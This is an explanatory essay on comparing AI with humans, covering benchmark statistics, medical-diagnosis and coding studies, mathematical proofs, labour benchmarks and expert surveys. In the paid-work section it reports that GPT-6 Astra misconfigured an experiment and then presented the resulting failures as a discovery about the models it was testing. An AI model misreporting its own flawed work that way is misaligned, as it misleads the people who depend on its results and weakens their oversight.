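If scores are normally distributed, about 63% of people score below a point 0.33 standard deviations above the average.

| Headline | Do the figures permit it? |
|---|---|
| "AI outscores the average of 30 people on a test" | Yes |
| "AI beats the average person" | Not quite, since the population's average could be 82% or slightly higher. The 30 people would also have to be typical of people in general |
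| "AI beats most people" | Only as a best guess. Given the uncertainty in the average, the AI may beat anywhere from 49% to 76% of them |
| "AI surpasses humans" | No, because about 37% of people would do better |
| "AI beats experts" | Only if the 30 people were experts, and then with the same reservations as for the average person |

Testing more people would help with the second headline but not the fourth. With 120 people and the same results, the interval would shrink to about 75.9 to 80.1, and the AI would be clearly above average, but 37% of individuals would still score higher. A full analysis would also allow for uncertainty in the AI's score, which could differ on another set of questions.

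These figures can't support a claim about the best person. A normal curve with this average and spread would put about one person in 30 above 100%, which is impossible, so it must be wrong near the top. They don't settle how a team would do either. If three people with a 78% chance of being right on each question voted, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 88% of the time:

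0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 ≈ 0.88.

In reality, people tend to find the same questions hard, so the gain would be smaller, but a team might well beat an AI that beats most of its members individually.

### Scales based on the world's population

The 63% in this example applies only to people like the 30 who took the test. Romero and colleagues propose replacing comparisons with a particular group with scales based on the world population. A system's level on a scale would show how few people succeed at tasks that hard.

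They use 18 scales of what a task demands, including reasoning, comprehension, attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and several kinds of knowledge. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads each test question and rates its demands on every scale from 0 to 5, following a written rubric.
2. The researchers look up how many people answered the question correctly in a real sample, such as the 15-year-olds who took the international PISA tests.
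3. A language model estimates how many people in the whole world would answer it correctly. It receives a description of the sample and has to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, language and other differences.
4. The researchers convert this share p into a level of difficulty,

L = −log_B(p), which means that p = 1/B^L.

B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3.

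The rubrics originally assumed a base of 10 for every scale. The researchers compared the ratings with the estimated success rates and found that the best-fitting base varied greatly, so the same level meant very different things on different scales.

| Scale | Estimated base | People who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much material the task contains) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
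| Original assumption | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 | Nearly the same share as at level 0 |

Comparing a system's "level 3" in attention with its "level 3" in knowledge would have been misleading on the original scales. After recalibrating them, the researchers concluded that current AI ranks higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in other abilities.

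However, the base of about 1 in the last row of the table means that questions rated as harder to understand were not much harder for people. On the scale for understanding other people's minds, questions with higher ratings even came out as easier, probably because there were too few of them. Either the ratings are wrong on these scales or the questions are a poor sample.

The extrapolation in step 3 is also doubtful. To check it, the researchers had language models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger people. On ICAR, a set of short reasoning tests, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, about half the error from using the subgroup's results unchanged. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the predictions correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for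 the subgroups' unchanged results, so the models' adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse.

Even the good result on ICAR came from a fairly easy test. Each subgroup was part of the sample that the model had to predict, so the two would have been similar anyway. The real task is to estimate the whole world's scores from a sample, and nobody has the true scores to check those estimates against. The top of each scale is especially uncertain. At base 10, only one person in 100,000 succeeds at level 5, and a test of a few thousand people can't measure a rate that low.

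A high level can also mean that few people have learned a skill, rather than that the skill is hard to learn. Fewer than one person in 10,000 can read Icelandic, so reading a simple Icelandic sentence would be above level 4 at base 10, although children in Iceland do it easily. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI can replace a profession usually learns more from comparing AI with members of that profession than with the world's population.

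### Equal conditions for different kinds of mind

Even with the right people, a test can favour one side. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a machine may fail where a person succeeds because the test hides the machine's competence. Researchers who study animals have long faced this problem. Chimpanzees can't speak but might still be able to learn the meanings of words, so researchers have tried teaching them signs.

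Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, which first require that people and programs face the same limits. Tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a program mistake one object for another. People don't make that mistake, but they may not be able to see the changes. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues gave programs a front end that imitated the blurred edges of human vision, and designed changes that fooled these programs. When people saw the changed pictures for less than a tenth of a second, they were also more likely to choose the wrong answer.

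A fair test also gives both sides the same instructions and knowledge. An image classifier has to choose a label from a fixed list, even when the picture looks like television static. A person shown the same picture would probably call it static, which isn't on the list. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people such pictures along with possible labels and asked them to guess which one a machine had chosen. The participants picked the machine's label much more often than they would have by chance. The machine's answers had looked absurd partly because it had to choose from the list, while people could describe the picture freely.

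Equal treatment doesn't always require identical tests. Firestone noted that researchers may have to adapt a task to each side for it to measure the same ability in both. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the researchers must then argue that the two versions are equivalent.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against a related bias he calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging animals or machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* he argues that some complaints about AI would also apply to humans if they were tested the same way. For example, Jia and Liang's misleading sentences lowered people's scores as well as those of reading programs. A critic who looked only at the programs might have assumed that good readers never fall for such tricks.

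Buckner's warning is a good reason to test people before calling a machine's error inhuman, but it doesn't show that people and machines fail for the same reasons. Human performance may also be the wrong standard for deciding whether to use a system. Passengers expect an autopilot to hold altitude more reliably than a tired pilot would, and they would not accept its failures just because pilots fail too.

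### Children and AI agents in a test for animals

Some researchers have taken Firestone's comparison with animals literally. The Animal-AI Environment is a virtual arena in which a player searches for food, and many of its tasks come from animal experiments. In one kind, food disappears behind a screen and the player has to remember that it still exists, an ability psychologists call object permanence. In another, the player has to move away from visible food to get around a barrier.

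In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris and colleagues gave these tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared them with 30 AI agents, including the two best from a 2019 competition. The children and the agents took the same test, unlike the bees and image classifiers in Shor's comparison.

The children and the agents did about equally well at simply moving to the food. The children were clearly better at getting around barriers, finding hidden food, and working out where food was by ruling out other places. Both did badly on tasks that required a tool.

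The simple tasks made this a much stronger study because they showed that the agents could steer. The agents' failures on the harder tasks are therefore more likely to come from lacking the abilities those tasks needed than from poor steering. But the children had spent years among real objects that roll behind furniture, so the two sides did not have equal knowledge. The results show what those agents could do after their training, but not what an agent with a child's experience would have learned.

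The agents are also old. In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models that can process images, such as GPT-4o, in the same arena. The models could do some of the tasks without special training, but the children still did better. Neither study can support a claim about the models of late 2026. The studies also can't show that an agent matches a particular animal, such as a crow or a dog, because no animals took the virtual test.

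### Microsoft's study of diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with physicians, and announced the results as *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

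MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that organizes a language model's work. It has one model play five doctors, who propose diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch costs and check for errors. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient from the study with repeated falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. OpenAI's GPT-5, run without the orchestrator, focused on nerve problems and missed the cause. MAI-DxO identified the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake, proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

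Microsoft had published an earlier version of the study in 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, in which Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. The AI or the physician started with two or three sentences about a patient, and could then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, had the full case and revealed a finding only when someone asked for it. For tests that were not in the published case, it made up plausible results. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

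A third model scored the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. A score of 4 or 5 meant that treatment would stay largely the same, and the diagnosis counted as correct. Microsoft's own physicians also scored 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model's verdict on only five. They thought the model had been too strict on four of those.

The human participants in the 2025 study were 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians typed their questions to the same gatekeeper and had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They spent about 12 minutes on each case.

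These physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. The rule made sense because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer, but it also took away resources that doctors normally use. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues either. The average physician got 20% of the cases right, and the best got 41%.

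The October study addressed part of this criticism by testing physicians with and without textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives both scores for the hard cases, 36% and 22%. The size of the AI's advantage depends heavily on which physician score a reporter compares it with.

| Comparison | AI system | Physicians | Ratio |
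|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, hard cases, no references | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2026, hard cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, hard cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) probably based its headline on a comparison with doctors who had no reference materials. Both ratios fit the figures, but the lower one is more relevant to medical practice because doctors can look things up at work.

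Which system beat the physicians is also less clear than the headlines suggest. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the hard cases, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The orchestrator added only about four points, though it also cut the estimated cost per case by roughly $3,000. It raised the hard-case score of a newer model, GPT-5.5, much more, from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Yusuf Yesil, a physician who comments on medical AI, also thinks the underlying models account for most of the performance (*Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, 2026).

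A more serious limit is that the physicians were all generalists working alone. In its 2025 announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft wrote that such cases often require several specialists. The correct answers came from published reports of cases that hospitals had already solved. The hospitals had more time and real patients, so their success is not a fair comparison with the AI's 83%, but it shows that beating one generalist is very different from beating a hospital. According to Сизов, Microsoft defines medical superintelligence as surpassing the strongest health systems that humans now run. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards that goal, but the study didn't test how far away the goal is.

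In 2025, Nori and colleagues also asked whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with whole teams. They argued that no single doctor could be expected to master such a wide range of cases. That is a good explanation of the physicians' low scores, and a reason not to use those scores to judge how good doctors are at their jobs.

The hard cases are also unusual because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone might do well on them but would alarm many patients in an ordinary clinic. The Stack described this worry as "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?", a reference to the advice that medical students should think of common illnesses before rare ones. The AI still beat the physicians on the emergency cases in the October study, though by a smaller margin, which partly addresses the worry.

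A correct final diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's work. In April 2026 a team led by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School tested language models on several stages of clinical reasoning. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. The orchestrator's first simulated doctor has to keep such a list, but Microsoft's accuracy figures measure only the final diagnosis.

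Another *Science* study that month also found that an AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors. The model relied on text alone, whereas doctors also use images, sounds and the patient's manner. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who was not involved, called such a system "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". But he said nobody yet knows how to introduce it in a way that improves care.

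Microsoft's figures support the claim that in simulated cases its system finds the published diagnosis far more often than generalists working alone, even when the generalists have references. The gap on the hard cases is too large to be due to chance, and in 2025 even the best physician was far behind. The figures don't support the claim that AI is better than doctors, which extends the result from generalists to all doctors and from diagnosing simulated cases to medical ability in general. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and physicians will independently assess the same patients.

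## Results outside the test

Studies with real patients, like the one Microsoft plans, check whether test scores have predictive validity. A test can rank systems correctly and still give a poor idea of how useful each one is. Suppose the share of a model's work that clients accept is always half its benchmark score. The two are then perfectly correlated, but clients accept only 40% of the work of a model that scores 80%. This benchmark would help a buyer choose between models, but it would not support a claim that a model equals a professional, because that depends on how much of the model's work clients accept and not only on how it ranks against other models.

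### Programmers with and without AI

In experiments before 2025, programmers finished artificial coding tasks 21% and 56% faster with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial METR ran to find out whether experienced programmers also worked faster with AI on their own projects. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average.

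The developers listed real bugs and features that they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because they had defined the tasks in advance, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or by splitting the work into more pieces. When they could use AI, they mostly chose a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers estimated

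S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks. S was 0.19, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39% and 38%.

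It was hard for AI to help these developers because they knew their projects unusually well, and the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, with strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models. The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but the gap between what the developers believed and the times recorded is still a good reason to distrust users' reports of how much time AI saves them.

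METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new developers took 4% less. The intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

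The trial also ran into a problem because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 70% on the other 40. The average saving across all 100 is 34%. If the developer holds back 30 of those 40 tasks, the average saving for the remaining 70 is about 19%.

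METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found time savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

Self-reported gains are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were slower with it. The two groups and measures differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. None of these studies covers the models of late 2026. METR has considered shorter, better-paid experiments, and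 trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

Benchmarks can overstate how useful AI-written code is, partly because of how they grade it. SWE-bench Verified counts a change to a program as correct if it passes automatic tests. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

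METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI, of which 265 had passed the tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2024 or 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. As a control, METR included 47 changes by people that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

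Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. Some rejected changes had untidy code, but others broke something else or did not fix the original problem.

METR doesn't treat this as proof that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after reviewers comment on it, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The study shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a project could use 60% of the model's changes without revising them.

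Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a test written for one particular fix may reject other valid ones. METR looked for such cases in a small sample and found them on one of 27 problems, so the errors in this benchmark mostly favoured the models.

More recent models also have trouble with software that companies use. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test based on private company code, in which Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first, completing 38.8% of its attempts. Private code makes memorized solutions unlikely, but the test's ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

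### Patients with chatbots

A model can also contain the right information but fail to convey it to the person who needs it. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this with Rebecca Payne and others in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, while a control group used any source they liked.

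| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Many left out important symptoms when they described the problem. The models often listed a relevant condition among several possibilities, but participants didn't always include it in their answers. Small differences in wording also changed the models' advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

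Bean's team also tried replacing the people with patients simulated by another language model. The simulated patients did better than people did and were a poor guide to where people would fail. This is a reason to wait for Microsoft's study with real patients, because MAI-DxO has so far got its information from a simulation that answers every question clearly.

GPT-4o was more useful in a setting designed around what its users needed. In a 2025 study by Penda Health and OpenAI, it checked clinicians' notes during visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The number of patients who later felt better did not clearly differ between the groups. Unlike most of Bean's participants, these clinicians knew which facts were medically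 important and could judge the advice. Neither study shows how well the public would do with the models of late 2026, which may be better at asking for missing symptoms.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a prediction tool that failed outside the test. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own validation, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. In old records, a prescription often showed that a doctor already suspected sepsis, but a tool meant to give early warning can't rely on that suspicion.

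### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics provides the best evidence that high test scores can carry over to achievements outside the test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI announced that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The next month, OpenAI published AI proofs of two famous conjectures, along with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

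Subhash Khot had proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many variables, each of which can take one of k values. Every rule in the puzzle links two variables in such a way that choosing a value for one determines the value of the other. If a solution can satisfy every rule, it is easy to find: try each value for one variable and follow the consequences. The conjecture is about puzzles that are nearly solvable. For every small ε there is a k such that it is NP-hard to distinguish

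puzzles in which some solution satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules

from

puzzles in which every solution satisfies at most a share ε.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, a method from the 1990s guarantees at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in OpenAI's proof.

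The local smoothing conjecture, proposed in 1991, limits how concentrated a wave can be on average over a stretch of time, even though the wave can form a sharp peak at a single moment. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found a proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

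These proofs avoid the main problems with benchmark scores. The models can't have memorized the solutions, because nobody had found any. They could draw on published ideas about the problems, but so could every mathematician who had tried. There was no answer key that might be wrong. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so a lucky guess or a persuasive but faulty argument will not pass. Nobody has to recruit a representative group of people for comparison, because mathematicians had failed to prove these conjectures for decades.

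Someone still has to check that the statement in Lean is the real conjecture. If a definition is wrong, or the assumptions contradict one another, Lean may accept a valid proof of something trivial. But reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading the whole proof.

A successful proof also doesn't show how often the system fails, and people seldom hear about the conjectures that AI tried and failed to prove. To measure how often it fails, researchers need a list of problems chosen in advance, such as the 68 Erdős problems given to Astra, which solved two. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes another such list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up entirely of unsolved research questions.

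Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain their answers to others. People had chosen both conjectures long before AI proved them, so the proofs don't test whether AI can choose good questions. A correct proof may also be of little use to readers. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of another AI proof. It concerns Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces inside atomic nuclei. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof. Without it, other people may have good reason to believe the theorem but be unable to learn why it is true.

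### Paid work

Few jobs have an automatic checker like Lean, so researchers who study paid work need people to judge the results. OpenAI used human judges for GDPval, a benchmark it released in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or building a spreadsheet. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

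At launch, judges rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4. These are impressive results for single, well-described tasks. But the comparisons measure only which work the judges prefer, and a client might be able to use both pieces or neither. The model also receives everything it needs at the start, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants.

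Critics disagree about which work such tests should cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval chose its fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. This is sensible for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but a claim about work in general needs a sample closer to GDPval's. How the tasks are written also matters. Epoch AI notes that the makers of APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, used language models to make their tasks harder, which may have made them less like normal work.

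The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gave very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, building plans and computer games. Half of them took a person more than 11 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were due to poor work, and others to incomplete or unusable files. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the figure was still under 5% in mid-2026, before the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

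Epoch AI tested newer models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee.

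| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 11 tasks from one research organization |
| Success | Judges rate the result at least as good as an expert's | A client would accept it | It meets the standard for an employee |
| Score | 83% of comparisons (March 2026) | Under 5% of projects (mid-2026) | 65% of requirements (October 2026) |

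The three scores are not on the same scale. Epoch AI's 65% doesn't mean the models could take over 65% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, and 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. A person who didn't check the setup could easily have believed this claim, so in this case the missing 35% might have ruined the rest of the work.

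In November, Epoch AI published results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading models on its index of many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither these two models nor the four others tested met the employee standard. The test covered eleven tasks at one organization, which can't represent all office work, and Epoch AI's staff set the standards themselves. But an employer's own standard is the right one for deciding whether AI can take over one of its tasks, and the result is direct evidence against the claim that these models match a human employee in general.

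### Is the gap growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI is improving much faster at tasks whose results are easy to verify than at open-ended ones, and calls this a "growing chasm". Success in mathematics and failure at Epoch AI fit this pattern. A plausible cause is that when a program can check answers, developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones, but it is much harder to reward good judgement about which experiment to run.

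In one test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers that AI agents wrote about their own open-ended research. This is good evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing requires the same comparison at several dates. METR's study of code changes came closest to doing this. Maintainers accepted more changes from newer models, but automatic scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance did (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). This is very weak evidence of a growing gap, and the models are now more than a year old.

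Some newer evidence suggests that AI is catching up on open-ended work. In February 2026, Epoch AI published an attempt by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, to hand his own tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. By October, the leading models met about two thirds of the requirements in a larger Epoch AI test. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from that test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The tasks and scoring had changed, so the two results can't establish how fast the models improved.

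Epoch AI also studied 7,524 accepted changes to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that AI models estimated would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. People who work on an AI programming tool may be unusually good at using one. Still, each change had to be good enough for the project to accept it, a requirement that SWE-bench lacks.

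*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects more enthusiastic reports. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, gave it open-ended assignments, including original academic research, and called it almost AGI. These cases show that it can sometimes do impressive work with little direction. They are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds, because enthusiasts choose which results to share.

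The size of the gap between AI's scores on verifiable and open-ended tasks can mislead. Suppose scores on verifiable tasks rise from 50% to 95% and then 99% over three years, while scores on open-ended tasks rise from 20% to 40% and then 65%. The gap grows from 30 points to 55 and then shrinks to 34, although AI improved steadily on open-ended tasks. It shrinks because scores on the verifiable tasks had little room left to rise. Forecasters therefore learn more from scores on open-ended tasks than from the size of the gap. As of November 2026, there is strong evidence that AI is worse at open-ended tasks than at verifiable ones, but too little to tell whether it is falling further behind on them.

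### Ability and adoption

Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. This separate claim could be true even if AI were equally good at every kind of task. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) compares AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, even though the motors could do the job long before then, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Likewise, a small effect on national productivity doesn't by itself show that AI can't do the work.

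To find out which is holding a system back, researchers can let it try the work where nothing prevents its use.

| Case | Could the system do the work? | Could people use it freely? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | Rarely | Yes | Ability |
| Members of the public with chatbots | It usually named the condition when tested alone | Yes | Communication between person and model |
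| Simple charts at Epoch AI | Usually | Yes | Little, and Epoch AI now partly automates the task |
| Self-driving cars, in places that resist them | Yes, more safely than people, according to Kapoor and colleagues | No | Rules and public opposition |

A researcher who looked at only one set of answers could easily misread the second row. They might conclude from the participants' answers that the models knew little medicine, or expect patients to benefit based on the models' answers.

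Adoption can follow quickly when ability was the only obstacle, as with Epoch AI's charts, but in medicine there are usually other obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even if AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to look for ways to speed up testing, for example by doing more of it in computer models. Predicting when patients will be able to take an effective AI-designed drug therefore requires different evidence from predicting when AI will design one.

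## Expert verdicts, surveys and forecasting questions

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether the new model, Astra, met the definition. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales disagreed. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, he said he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

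None of them reported a measurement. A verdict like this depends on what the speaker has seen and what the speaker means by AGI, and self-interest can affect both. Brockman surely knew Astra better than Walsh did, but OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh remarked that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. A verdict is more useful when the speaker also gives a definition and the evidence, because others can then check them.

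### One survey, two dates

Asking many experts averages out some individual quirks, but it doesn't remove the effect of how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, not what would be adopted.

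| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. For any year t,

P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t),

so the dates in the last column should be no later than those beside them. The 50% date is 69 years later.

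Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have considered physical work when they pictured an occupation but not when they pictured a task, or have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions.

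The gap also appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 researchers the same two questions. The researchers put even odds on machines that do every task by about 2061, but on full automation of labour only by about 2138.

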